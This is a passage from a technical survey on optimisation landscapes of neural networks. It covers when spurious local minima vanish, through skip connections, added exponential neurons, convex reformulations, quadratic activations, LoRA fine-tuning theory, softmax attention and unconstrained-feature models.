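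*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) shows that a width proportional to the smaller of the input and output dimensions is enough, with high probability, for exponential convergence to the lowest loss from a random Gaussian start. The result holds for gradient flow and for gradient descent with small enough steps. Under the squared loss, a two-layer linear network has a benign landscape at any width, so in that case the extra neurons guarantee the speed of convergence.

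Petit and colleagues still describe a general theory of global training for finite nonlinear networks as elusive. Existing proofs require a near-linear scaling, a starting point close to a good solution, or special structure in the network or data.

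## Changing the architecture or the objective to remove spurious minima

Adding neurons does not remove every spurious minimum, but changing the network's connections or its objective can also help. Several such changes make every local minimum global in theory. A change is useful only if solving the new problem also gives a good fit to the original data with a reasonable amount of computation.

### A linear connection from input to output

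The three-neuron teacher has spurious minima at every student width from three up. They disappear if the student also learns a linear function of the input, so that its output is

f(x) = b·x + Σ sᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x).

Here each wᵢ has length 1, and sᵢ is the neuron's output weight multiplied by the original length of its weight vector. Zimmermann and colleagues study the population squared loss with Gaussian inputs. They assume that the teacher has positive output weights and weight vectors that lie in one plane, and that the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Every local minimum with nonnegative student output weights is then an exact fit, in any input dimension.

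The proof again splits ReLU(z) into |z|/2 and z/2. The connection can absorb the linear half, so the loss becomes

L = L_abs + ½‖b − b\*‖².

L_abs is the loss with |z|/2 as the activation in both networks, and b\* is the value of b at which the linear parts of the student and teacher agree. At a local minimum b equals b\*, since moving b towards b\* always lowers the loss. The remaining parameters are then at a local minimum of L_abs.

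### Why student and teacher lines alternate

Negating a neuron's weight vector doesn't change L_abs, so only the line through the origin along that vector matters. Zimmermann and colleagues first show that, at a local minimum, every student neuron with positive output weight lies in the span of the teacher's weight vectors, which reduces the problem to lines in a plane. They also show that any local minimum where a student neuron has zero output weight is an exact fit.

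Now imagine testing the student's error with a probe neuron at angle γ. Let F(γ) be the average of the probe's output times the error (student minus teacher), up to a constant factor. The derivative of the loss with respect to sᵢ is proportional to F at the neuron's angle, and the derivative with respect to the angle is proportional to sᵢF′. At a critical point, F and F′ are therefore both zero on every student line. If no student line coincides with a teacher line, the argument continues as follows:

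1. Between neighbouring lines, F is a combination of cos γ, sin γ, γ cos γ and γ sin γ. If the gap between two student lines contains no teacher line, the four zero conditions at its ends force F to be zero throughout.
2. If the gap does contain a teacher line, F is negative inside it and F″ is negative at both ends.
3. F″ is continuous and neighbouring gaps share an end, so either every gap contains a teacher line or none does. The teacher's lines must lie somewhere, so every gap contains one, and there are at most as many student lines as teacher lines.
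4. If two student neurons share a line, turning them in opposite directions changes the loss at second order by a positive multiple of F″. This is negative, so the point is not a local minimum.

Each student neuron therefore needs its own line, and a student wider than the teacher has too many neurons to be at a spurious minimum. When lines coincide, the proof uses the student's weight on each line minus the teacher's.

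For example, suppose two teacher neurons of weight 1 lie on lines 30° to either side of the line containing both student neurons. With the best total weight, the student's loss is about 0.028. The student outputs zero on inputs perpendicular to its line, where the teacher's output is positive, so moving the two student neurons apart adds output there. In the three-neuron counterexample, the student already outputs too much along the crease, so moving the neurons apart fails.

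If student and teacher have equal widths, the lines can alternate exactly, and the proof needs a different direction along which the loss decreases. Moving in this direction rotates every student neuron the same way, by amounts that depend on the neighbouring gaps, and adjusts the output weights at the same time. An AI-assisted proof search found the inequality that shows the curvature is negative along this direction. The proof checker Lean has verified it, but Zimmermann and colleagues could not turn the calculation into a proof short and readable enough for a conference paper.

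### The conjecture for higher dimensions

The theorem does not cover the orthonormal teachers for which Safran and Shamir found spurious minima, because six orthonormal vectors span six dimensions rather than a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary. Their results on the teacher's span and on idle neurons hold in every dimension, although they require positive teacher weights when the span is a plane. The alternation argument does not extend to every dimension, because it relies on the order of lines around a circle, and they know of no substitute in higher dimensions.

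The method also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, because it uses an exact formula for the average product of two neurons' outputs under Gaussian inputs, and deeper networks have no such formula. The theorem does not rule out spurious minima with negative output weights or show that all the saddles are strict, so it does not fully establish that the landscape is benign.

For finite datasets labelled by the teacher, Zimmermann and colleagues prove a weaker result. For any fixed radius r, if the inputs approximate a Gaussian distribution closely enough, every point that has nonnegative output weights and the lowest loss within distance r has zero loss. The required closeness depends on r, so a spurious minimum with a very small basin could still exist.

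Within these limits, the connection makes the original problem easier without replacing it. The student still fits the same labels, and a plain ReLU network with two more neurons can compute the same function, because b·x = ReLU(b·x) − ReLU(−b·x).

### Nonlinear residual networks

Practitioners already use connections that skip layers, in residual networks. Hardt and Ma had named the extension of their linear result to nonlinear residual networks as a major open problem. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, settled for a more modest goal. The network has the form

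f(x) = w·(x + V g(x)),

where g can be any network, however deep, and w, V and the parameters of g are all trained. For any data and any loss that is convex and smooth in the output, no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor, under mild regularity conditions.

The proof finds a way down from every worse point. Let w\* be the weights of a better linear predictor. If w is not zero, change w in the direction w\* − w and V in the direction −w(w\*ᵀV)/‖w‖². To first order, the output on each example then changes in proportion to

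w\*·x − f(x).

Every output moves straight towards the linear predictor's output, and the loss falls because it is convex in the outputs. If w is zero, this direction does not exist, but Shamir shows that the point then has either a nonzero gradient or a direction of negative curvature.

A guarantee that local minima are no worse than the best linear predictor is weak. It would not exclude Yun and colleagues' spurious minima for plain ReLU networks, which have exactly the loss of the best linear fit. It does exclude minima with higher loss, such as a network whose neurons are all off when a linear predictor could do better.

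Later work extended the comparison to other residual networks, but still did not show that their local minima match the network's own global minimum. Shamir had left open the case of several outputs. Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018), in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*, resolved it for a type of arbitrarily deep residual network with any activation. They showed that its local minima are no worse than the global minimum of a corresponding classical model, and are better when the residual part supplies useful features. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, compared networks of several successive residual blocks with the same linear benchmark.

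Even this guarantee can be hard to use. Shamir gives the example ½(w(1 + εv) − 1)², which has a saddle at w = 0, v = −1/ε with a loss of ½. The Hessian's eigenvalues there are ε and −ε, so for small ε the saddle is far from the origin and almost flat. Weight decay would keep the parameters from drifting that far, but it can create a new trap. The loss

(w(1 + v) − 1)² + ¼(w² + v²)

has a spurious minimum near (−1, −1.6), with a value of about 1.05, while its global minimum is about 0.15. The data term is the toy loss from the first section with one weight shifted by 1, so its two branches of solutions are no longer equally far from the origin. The penalty stops descent before it reaches the farther branch.

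Shamir proved a guarantee for training with SGD by sending the skip connection directly to the output, as in f(x) = w·x + v·g(x). The loss is then convex in w and v for any fixed g. With a suitable step size and parameters restricted to a bounded region, SGD reaches a point after T steps whose loss exceeds that of the best linear predictor in the region by at most order 1/√T. The proof allows the features g to change adversarially during training, so it cannot show that they become useful.

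### An added exponential neuron

Some redesigns claim far more. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, changed the output of an arbitrary network f to

f(x) + a exp(w·x + b)

and added a penalty ½λa² to the loss. Their theorem for binary classification needs no condition on the network's width, depth or activation.

The unused-direction argument for linear networks gives a short version of the proof. Let S be the derivative of the data loss with respect to a. The derivative with respect to b is aS, because the exponential is its own derivative. At a critical point S + λa = 0 and aS = 0, which together give a = 0. The new neuron therefore contributes nothing, and small changes to w and b leave the loss unchanged. The points they lead to are also local minima, so S is zero at all of them:

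Σ gᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) = 0,

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. If the inputs are distinct, these exponentials are linearly independent functions of w, so every gᵢ is zero. With a convex loss, no example's loss can then be any lower.

*Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) extended the theorem to regression and multi-class classification by adding one exponential neuron per output. At every local minimum of the new loss, the original network's parameters are a global minimum of the original loss.

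The theorem does not guarantee that local minima exist. By the argument above, with distinct inputs and the squared loss, any local minimum of the new loss fits every label exactly. If the original network is too small to do that, the new loss has no local minima and the theorem is vacuously true.

Saddles can also remain a problem. Liang and colleagues show that if a linear function can classify the training data correctly, every second-order critical point of the new loss is a global minimum. If the data need a polynomial of degree p > 1, their result covers only points where the loss does not fall at any order up to 2p, so it does not rule out non-strict saddles.

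### Minima at infinity

The one-weight ReLU example shows where the spurious minima go. Its loss, (1 − ReLU(w))², is stuck at 1 for every negative w. With an exponential neuron, and with its input weight merged into b because there is only one input value, the loss becomes

(1 − ReLU(w) − a eᵇ)² + λa².

When w is negative, the best choice of a for a given b leaves a loss of λ/(e²ᵇ + λ). For λ = 1 this is 0.5 at b = 0 and about 0.00005 at b = 5. Descent can therefore continue forever by increasing b and shrinking a, while the ReLU stays off and w receives no gradient. The combined model comes to fit the label through the exponential neuron alone, without any improvement in the original network.

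The trick does not even need a neural network. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, applied it to any loss L(θ) whose global minimum is zero, by minimising

L(θ)(1 + (a eᵇ − 1)²) + λa²

over θ, a and b. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives a = 0 and then L(θ) = 0, so every critical point solves the original problem.

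If descent starts at the best affine fit in the three-point ReLU example, where L is 2/3, the gradient with respect to θ is the original gradient multiplied by a positive number. It is therefore still zero, and only a and b can move. With λ = 1 and the best a for each b, the new loss is about 1.07 at b = 0 and falls towards 2/3 as b grows. Descent continues indefinitely without changing θ or reducing the original error.

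Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi leave readers to judge whether removing minima this way is "trivial, deep, or both". Kawaguchi and Kaelbling warn that their theorem does not guarantee efficient training. These changes replace the original problem with one that satisfies the wording of the guarantee, because a minimum at infinity does not count as a local minimum. Gradient descent can therefore make no useful progress on a loss even when every local minimum is global.

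### A loss designed for Gaussian inputs

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, replaced the squared loss with one whose local minima are all global and reveal the teacher network's weights. Their result assumes Gaussian inputs and a teacher with nonnegative output weights and linearly independent weight vectors.

The idea is easiest to see for an orthonormal ReLU teacher with output weights of 1. Let y be its label for input x, let u be a unit vector, and consider the average

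E[y h(u·x)], with h(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3.

The polynomial h is the fourth Hermite polynomial. For Gaussian inputs it isolates one component of the ReLU, and the average equals −Σ(u·vᵢ)⁴/√(2π), where the vᵢ are the teacher's weight vectors. Minimising this average maximises the sum of fourth powers. The squares (u·vᵢ)² sum to at most 1, and the sum of their squares has a local maximum only when one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. The local minima are therefore exactly the vectors vᵢ and −vᵢ. The average of y(vᵢ·x) can be used to choose the sign, since it is ½ for the teacher's direction and −½ for its reverse.

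The squared loss has spurious minima for many of these teachers, so changing the loss makes their weights easier to recover. But the method requires that the input distribution is known and that the labels come from such a teacher. Recovering the weights is the same as ordinary training only under these assumptions. If the labels come from elsewhere, minimising the designed loss need not give a network that fits them.

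### Penalties that scale with the network

Sun and colleagues view the exponential neuron as an extension of earlier work on local minima with a special sparse structure. In matrix sensing, this structure was a zero column. *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* (Haeffele and Vidal, 2015) generalised this to sums of parallel subnetworks. The result requires that multiplying all the weights of a subnetwork by t multiplies both its output and the penalty on its weights by tᵖ, for some fixed p. If the loss is also convex in the output, any local minimum at which one subnetwork has only zero weights is global.

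To see why, suppose the idle subnetwork has small weights tw. Its output and its penalty both grow as tᵖ, so their combined effect on the objective has the same sign at every small t. At a local minimum, this effect cannot be negative for any w, so no subnetwork can reduce the loss by more than its penalty adds to the objective. This is also the condition for a global minimum of the convex problem over all sums of subnetworks.

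It matters that the penalty's power matches the network's. Ordinary weight decay is quadratic, so it matches a ReLU neuron with one layer of input weights and one of output weights, for which p = 2. For the three-weight loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², p is 3, and quadratic weight decay turned the origin into a spurious minimum. With the cubic penalty 0.1(|w₁|³ + |w₂|³ + |w₃|³), moving all three weights from the origin to a small t > 0 changes the penalised loss by about −2t³ + 0.3t³ = −1.7t³, so the origin is no longer a minimum.

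However, matching the penalty does not ensure that every local minimum has an idle subnetwork, which the theorem requires to guarantee that the minimum is global. In the three-point ReLU example with weight decay of 0.1, the two neurons share the constant fit, so neither is idle, and the spurious minimum remains.

### Solving for the output weights

The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so another option is to eliminate them from the optimisation. *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* (Dus, 2026) studies a method that computes the best output weights by linear regression for each setting of the hidden weights. Training then minimises the remaining error over the hidden weights alone.

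This approach would work well if the hidden features could span any subspace of a given dimension. With one output, the only critical points would then be exact fits and subspaces perpendicular to the labels, and the latter are maxima. Dus finds that these properties carry over to features computed by a neural network, except where the features lose rank, and adds regularisation for that case.

The features of a ReLU network can lose rank over whole regions of weight space. If three neurons are active on all three points of the earlier example, their outputs are affine functions of the input, so the features have rank 2. Even with the best output weights, the error is then at least 2/3 for every nearby choice of hidden weights. Eliminating the last layer by solving for its best weights therefore leaves a smaller problem that still has this spurious minimum.

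### Convex reformulations

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks Are Convex Regularizers*, rewrote the training of a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay as a convex problem. The convex problem covers all the cells of the landscape at once, where a cell is a region in which the pattern of on and off neurons stays fixed.

Inside a cell, a neuron's output on the data depends linearly on the product u of its input weights (including the offset) and its output weight. Rescaling can change the relative sizes of the two layers' weights without changing this product. Weight decay of strength c on both layers then adds a penalty of at least 2c‖u‖, which is convex in u. The convex problem has two vectors u for every possible activation pattern, one for positive and one for negative output weights, with linear constraints that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. If the network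 is wide enough to represent the solution, the convex problem has the same global minimum as the original training problem.

The three-point example has six patterns. With weight decay of 0.1, its spurious minimum has an objective of about 0.80 and uses only the pattern in which a neuron is on for all three points. The convex problem allows a small amount s of the neuron ReLU(x) to be added under a different pattern. This lowers the squared error by about 0.73s and raises the penalty by 0.2s, so the point is not a minimum of the convex problem. The exact fit, with an objective of 0.4, is also a feasible solution.

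The price is the number of patterns. For N inputs of dimension d in general position and neurons without offsets, there are

2[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is polynomial in N when d is fixed but grows very quickly with d. For 1,000 examples with 10 inputs each, it is about 5 × 10²¹. Using only a sample of the patterns keeps the problem convex, but its solution is then optimal only among networks that use those patterns.

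The reformulation therefore solves the original regularised problem exactly, but the convex problem is small enough to be practical only for low-dimensional data. The original landscape is also unchanged, so gradient descent on the network's own weights can still reach the spurious minimum at 0.80. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2025) uses the convex problem as a theoretical tool to describe the global minima and other critical points of the original network.

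## Nonlinear models where the factorisation argument still works

Parts of the factorisation proof carry over to some nonlinear models in which the loss depends on the trained weights through a matrix product, or nearly so. However, each of these models relies on an assumption that an ordinary deep network trained from scratch does not meet.

### Quadratic activations

With the activation φ(t) = t², a network with d inputs, one hidden layer and output weights aᵢ computes

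f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀAx, where A = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

The output is a weighted sum of the entries of A, with weight xⱼxₖ on entry (j, k). Each training example is therefore one measurement of A, and the squared loss is a matrix sensing loss. The rank of A is at most the number of neurons.

In *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017) fixed the output weights and trained only the hidden layer. They proved that the landscape is benign for any dataset if at least d output weights are positive and at least d are negative, which requires at least 2d neurons.

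A short proof uses the gradient G of the loss with respect to A. The loss is convex in A, so any point with G = 0 is a global minimum. The proof starts from a critical point with no direction of negative curvature.

1. The gradient with respect to wᵢ is 2aᵢGwᵢ, so Gwᵢ = 0 for every neuron with a nonzero output weight. If the weight vectors of the positive neurons span the input space, then G = 0.
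2. If they don't span it, they are linearly dependent, because there are at least d of them. Some combination Σ cᵢwᵢ is then zero without every cᵢ being zero. Moving each positive neuron's weight vector by (cᵢ/aᵢ)u, for a small vector u, changes A only by a positive multiple of uuᵀ. The loss must not fall at second order, so uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every u.
3. The same argument for the negative neurons gives G = 0 or uᵀGu ≤ 0 for every u. Together with step 2, this leaves only G = 0.

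Both signs are necessary because a positive neuron can only add to the output, the same limitation as with split ReLU neurons.

In 2018, Du and Lee found a different sufficient width, which Venturi and colleagues report as √(2N) neurons for N training examples. With 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, that is 347 neurons, compared with 1,568 under the condition of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. Their condition does not grow with the dataset, so for the same number of inputs it requires fewer neurons than Du and Lee's above about 1.2 million examples.

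### Training the output weights too

The guarantee fails if the output weights are also trained. *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann, 2020) gives a counterexample for any width, in which all the labels are positive, all the hidden weights are zero and all the output weights are negative. Small changes to the weights can only keep the outputs at zero or make them negative, so the point is a spurious local minimum. The single square neuron with v = −1 and w = 0 is the smallest case of this example.

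These minima are flat because, while the hidden weights are zero, the output weights can change sign without affecting the loss. The loss can then fall. Venturi and colleagues proved that networks with at least 2d + 1 neurons have no spurious valleys when both layers are trained.

Kazemipour and colleagues also found a simple repair, adding a trainable multiple of ‖x‖² to the output. Except from a set of starting points with zero volume, gradient descent can then get stuck only where G has no negative eigenvalues or no positive ones. The derivative with respect to the new weight is the trace of G, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. This sum is zero at a critical point, so wherever gradient descent gets stuck, all the eigenvalues are zero and the fit is optimal. They prove that gradient descent with small steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point if there are at least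 d neurons. In their experiments with 10 inputs, the modified networks reached a global minimum when they had 10 or more neurons, while unmodified networks sometimes got stuck.

All these results depend on the output being linear in A. That linearity also limits what the network can learn, because fitting A is linear regression on products of pairs of inputs. Neurons beyond the first d add no expressive power. For softplus, a smoothed ReLU, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove only local convergence. In their simulations with 10 inputs and 100 examples, every run reached a global minimum once the network had at least 13 neurons.

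### Deeper quadratic networks

Stacking L quadratic layers gives polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ, which are much more expressive than the quadratics a single layer gives. Kazemipour and colleagues tried to extend their result to these deeper networks by inserting a linear layer after each quadratic one. They also added a penalty ‖QQᵀ − I‖² for each quadratic layer's weight matrix Q, which pushes the rows of Q towards being orthonormal.

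In their informal statement of the theorem, every critical point of the penalised loss is a global minimum if the network is wide enough. This cannot be true as stated, because the gradient also vanishes when all the weights are zero. The proof sketch assumes a reasonable starting point, so the result is better read as a claim about training from such a start than about the whole landscape.

The required width also grows quickly with the number of inputs, d. With two quadratic layers, the theory requires about d² units between them, or roughly 615,000 for a 784-pixel image. Kazemipour and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits reduced to 11 inputs, where the threshold is 121 units. Training reached the global minimum with far fewer, which their theory does not explain.

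### Low-rank fine-tuning in the linearised regime

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method for large models, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it. The layer then uses

W₀ + UVᵀ,

where U and V have r columns each. For a 768 by 768 matrix and r = 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. One factor usually starts at random values and the other at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained network.

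The loss depends on U and V only through the product X = UVᵀ, but the network's output is a nonlinear function of X. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) replaces the output with its linear approximation around the pretrained network. This is reasonable if the correction stays small, and the paper cites experiments in which many, but not all, language tasks met this condition. With K outputs and N examples, the loss then depends on KN weighted sums of the entries of X, and for the usual loss functions it is convex in X.

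Their theorem requires

r(r + 1)/2 > KN

and a slightly perturbed loss, with a small random quadratic penalty on the factors. For almost every such perturbation, all second-order critical points are global minima. The proof stacks U on top of V to form a matrix Q with r columns:

1. At a critical point, (S + λI + P)Q = 0. Here P is the perturbation, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and S is a combination of KN fixed matrices.
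2. If the columns of Q are linearly independent, the matrix in brackets sends r independent vectors to zero. A symmetric matrix has to satisfy r(r + 1)/2 independent equations to do that, and S supplies only KN adjustable numbers. If r(r + 1)/2 is larger than KN, almost no P allows it.
3. The columns of Q are therefore dependent, and a rotation turns one of them into a zero column. As in matrix sensing, a second-order critical point with a spare column is a global minimum when the loss is convex in the product.

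Du and Lee had used the same dimension count for quadratic networks. With K = 1, it gives their width of about √(2N).

For 32 examples and two outputs, the theorem requires a rank of 11. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a linearised version of the language model RoBERTa on six tasks of this size. Runs with different ranks reached the same loss as runs that trained the full matrices, but lower ranks took longer. With 10,000 examples the required rank would be 200, whereas typical LoRA ranks are 4, 8 or 16. The theorem also does not cover the unperturbed loss used in practice, although a minimum of the perturbed loss is nearly optimal for it.

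The dimension count does not need the linear approximation. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large enough rank and a generic perturbation still force every critical point of the actual nonlinear network to have dependent columns. The last step of the argument fails, however. Training can use the spare column to make small changes to X, but a loss that is not convex in X can have a spurious minimum that no small change improves. The paper shows that such losses exist for every LoRA rank of two or more, even with the perturbation.

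### Low-rank fine-tuning without linearisation

A weaker form of convexity is enough for a partial guarantee. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) assumes that the best correction has a low rank r\*, no larger than r. For corrections X of rank at most r within some distance of the best one, it also assumes a lower bound α > 0 on how strongly the loss pulls X back towards the best correction, and an upper bound β on the loss's curvature.

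If β < 2α, every second-order critical point in this region is a global minimum. Otherwise, spurious ones can exist, but they must use every column, have a smallest singular value σᵣ at least 2α/β times the r\*-th one, and lie far from the best correction.

Kim and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to end at such a point, because it starts at X = 0 and weight decay favours low rank. They tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Runs from the usual start reached a low-rank solution. A run from a large random start ended at a spurious solution with high rank, large weights and poor test accuracy, but runs from smaller random starts did not. These results support their explanation but do not prove that the usual start always succeeds.

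Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, asked how much extra rank would rule out the spurious points altogether. They define

δ = (β − α)/(β + α),

where α and β are now the smallest and largest curvature in low-rank directions, along the line from the best correction to the critical point. This plays the role of the RIP constant for the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in classification, whose curvature changes from point to point. If α is positive, every second-order critical point that meets these bounds is a global minimum when

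r/r\* > (2δ/(1 − δ))².

The right-hand side equals (β/α − 1)². For matrix sensing, the sharp RIP threshold can be written as r/r\* > (δ/(1 − δ))², so the LoRA theorem requires four times the rank at the same δ.

The table applies both results to the values that Kim and colleagues estimated on the sentiment task. The last column is only a rough guide, because the two papers define α and β slightly differently.

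| LoRA rank r | β/α | Least σᵣ at a spurious point, relative to the r\*-th singular value (Kim and colleagues) | Required r/r\* (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.25 | 49 |
| 16 | 18.7 | 0.11 | 313 |
| 32 | 321 | 0.006 | about 102,000 |
| 64 | α is negative | no result | no result |

As the rank increases, the required multiple grows much faster than the rank itself, so adding columns can move a problem further from the guarantee, as in matrix sensing. The best correction in this experiment had rank 3, so none of the ranks in the table comes near the requirement. Kim and colleagues estimated the constants from 1,000 random samples, which can miss the worst directions, so the true ratios may be even higher.

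Zhang and colleagues did not compute δ for their networks, because computing RIP constants exactly is NP-hard in general. Instead, they measured the curvature in 24 directions while fine-tuning one matrix of the language model MPNet to judge whether one sentence implies another. At the start of training, 8 of the Hessian's 24 eigenvalues were negative, so no positive α can hold over the whole landscape for the larger ranks they tested. The negative eigenvalues had disappeared by the middle of training for ranks of 64 and above, but one or two remained at the end for rank 4.

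At the start, the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature, which is never negative, already varied by a factor of about 33 between directions. With that ratio, the theorem requires a rank of about 1,000 times r\*, more than the matrix's 768 rows.

In the same task, ten epochs of training (passes through the data) reduced the loss to 0.951 at rank 1 and 0.865 at rank 512. Smaller ranks can represent fewer corrections and may also train more slowly, so this difference does not show that spurious minima caused their higher loss.

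LoRA differs from training from scratch because it starts from pretrained weights. The theorems require a good low-rank correction near those weights and a loss that is close to convex between the pretrained and corrected weights. A randomly initialised network meets neither condition, and the theorems assume that the original weights have already been trained successfully.

### Softmax attention

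For a query vector z, an attention layer averages the vectors z′ in the prompt, with weights proportional to exp(z′ᵀUz), and multiplies the average by a matrix V. The matrices U and V are both trained.

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, study a layer with a single attention head that has to classify a new input x. Its prompt is an infinitely long list of labelled examples from two classes. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with means m₊ and m₋ and the same covariance Γ. The head's output then simplifies to

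f(x) = w·x + b + r σ(s₀ + s·x),

where σ is the sigmoid and s₀ depends only on how common each class is. The other coefficients are functions of U and V. For example, w is the product of a trainable block of U, the fixed matrix Γ and a trainable vector from V.

For such data, the best possible classifier uses an affine score w\*·x + b\*, so it does not need the sigmoid term. Gabet and colleagues use this to prove that the population logistic loss has a benign landscape whenever m₊ ≠ −m₋:

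1. For any fixed s, the loss is convex in w, b and r. The best classifier is always available, by setting w = w\*, b = b\* and r = 0. If the gradient with respect to these three coefficients is zero, the loss is therefore as low as possible.
2. If the vector from V is not zero, small changes to U and V can produce any small change in the coefficients. A critical point in U and V is then also a critical point in the coefficients, and by step 1 it is a global minimum.
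3. If the vector is zero, some changes to the coefficients are out of reach at first order. Gabet and colleagues show that such a critical point is either optimal or has a direction of negative curvature.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble the lifting argument for deep linear networks. When the means are exactly opposite, step 2 fails and the theorem does not apply.

Even with this guarantee, the parameters can diverge while the loss approaches its minimum. Let r = R and s = c/R for a fixed vector c. As R grows, the sigmoid becomes nearly linear over the data, and its contribution approaches Rσ(s₀) + σ′(s₀)c·x. Adjusting b and w can cancel both terms, so the classifier approaches the best one as R goes to infinity. Gabet and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges from starts near certain global minima and, for balanced classes with opposite means, from a special set of starting points. They do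 not show that it follows a diverging path like this one.

The most important assumption is that the task does not need the nonlinearity. Gabet and colleagues also consider removing noise from points drawn from two clusters, which requires estimating which cluster each point came from. The best predictor is then nonlinear, so fixing s at an arbitrary value can prevent the layer from representing it, and step 1 no longer works. Two heads can represent this predictor exactly, and SGD came close to it in a two-dimensional experiment, but there is no landscape theorem for the task. Real language models also have finite prompts and many layers, whose inputs change as the layers below them learn.

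### The last layer with free features

The final layer of a classifier multiplies a vector of features, computed by the layers below, by a weight matrix W. The features form a matrix H with one column per training example, and the network's outputs are WH plus an offset for each class. The unconstrained-features model treats every entry of H as a free variable, so training becomes a two-factor problem with a loss that is convex in the product WH.

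*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that the unconstrained features model has a benign landscape under the cross-entropy loss with weight decay on both factors. The theorem requires more features than classes. At the global minima, all examples of a class have the same features, and the features of different classes are equally far apart, so with three classes they point in directions 120° apart. Researchers had observed this pattern, called neural collapse, late in the training of real classifiers.

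The spare-column argument explains why the number of features matters. Let G be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the product, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the strengths of the penalties ½λ₁‖W‖² and ½λ₂‖H‖². If there are more features than classes, some unit vector u satisfies Wu = 0. At a critical point, WᵀG + λ₂H = 0, so uᵀH = 0 as well, and neither factor uses the direction u. Adding sauᵀ to W and subᵀ to H, for a small number s, changes the objective at second order by

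s²(aᵀGb + ½λ₁‖a‖² + ½λ₂‖b‖²).

If this is never negative, no singular value of G exceeds √(λ₁λ₂). This bound and the zero gradient together are the condition for a global minimum of the convex problem in the product. When there are as many features as classes, W can be invertible, which leaves no spare direction. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) covers that case too, for both cross-entropy and the squared loss. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) proves a related strict-saddle result without weight decay.

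The unconstrained features model assumes that each example's features can vary independently. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) presents this as an extreme version of overparameterisation and notes that the model "has no hope of generalizing to a test set", because its features are defined only on the training data.

Even on the training data, the assumption removes spurious minima that real networks have. At the best affine fit in the three-point ReLU example, raising the features of the outer two examples and lowering those of the middle one would reduce the loss. The model with free features allows these changes, so this point is not even critical there. In the actual network, the same weights produce all three sets of features, and the three examples' contributions to the gradient of those weights cancel exactly.

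Adding another trainable layer above the free features also breaks the guarantee. The outputs are then W₂W₁H, a product of three factors. As in deep linear networks, the point where all three factors are zero is a local minimum under any positive weight decay. It is spurious if the penalty is weak enough for a good fit to have a lower total loss. A ReLU between the two layers does not change this, because W₂ReLU(W₁H) is just as small near zero.

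## Whether the absence of spurious minima makes training tractable

A landscape guarantee that holds for every target can't explain why gradient descent learns practical targets but not parities. To study the difference, Furman and colleagues looked for a model simple enough to analyse but able to represent hard targets such as parities. Deep linear networks represent only linear functions, so they can't represent these targets. Kernel methods compare each new input with every training example, so a target that needs exponentially many examples also takes exponentially long to evaluate. Tree tensor networks avoid both limitations.

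### Trees of multilinear maps

A deep linear network is a chain of matrices, each of which maps one vector to another. A tree tensor network replaces the chain with a tree. Each node combines several vectors with a multilinear map, which is linear in each input when the others are fixed. The product xy is the simplest example. The trainable weights are the coefficients of these maps, and a tree without branches is a deep linear network.

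The nodes can act as logic gates. Encode the bit 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). For inputs p = (p₀, p₁) and q = (q₀, q₁), an AND gate computes

(p₀q₀ + p₀q₁ + p₁q₀, p₁q₁),

and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, computes

(p₀q₀ + p₁q₁, p₀q₁ + p₁q₀).

A tree of such gates can compute any Boolean formula in which each variable appears once. A tree of n − 1 XOR gates computes the parity of n bits, and replacing some of them with gates that ignore one or both inputs gives the parity of any subset.

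### The theorem and its minimum-norm condition

Furman and colleagues study the squared loss averaged over all possible inputs. They prove that, for every target the network can represent exactly, every local minimum of minimum norm is a global minimum. A parameter setting has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

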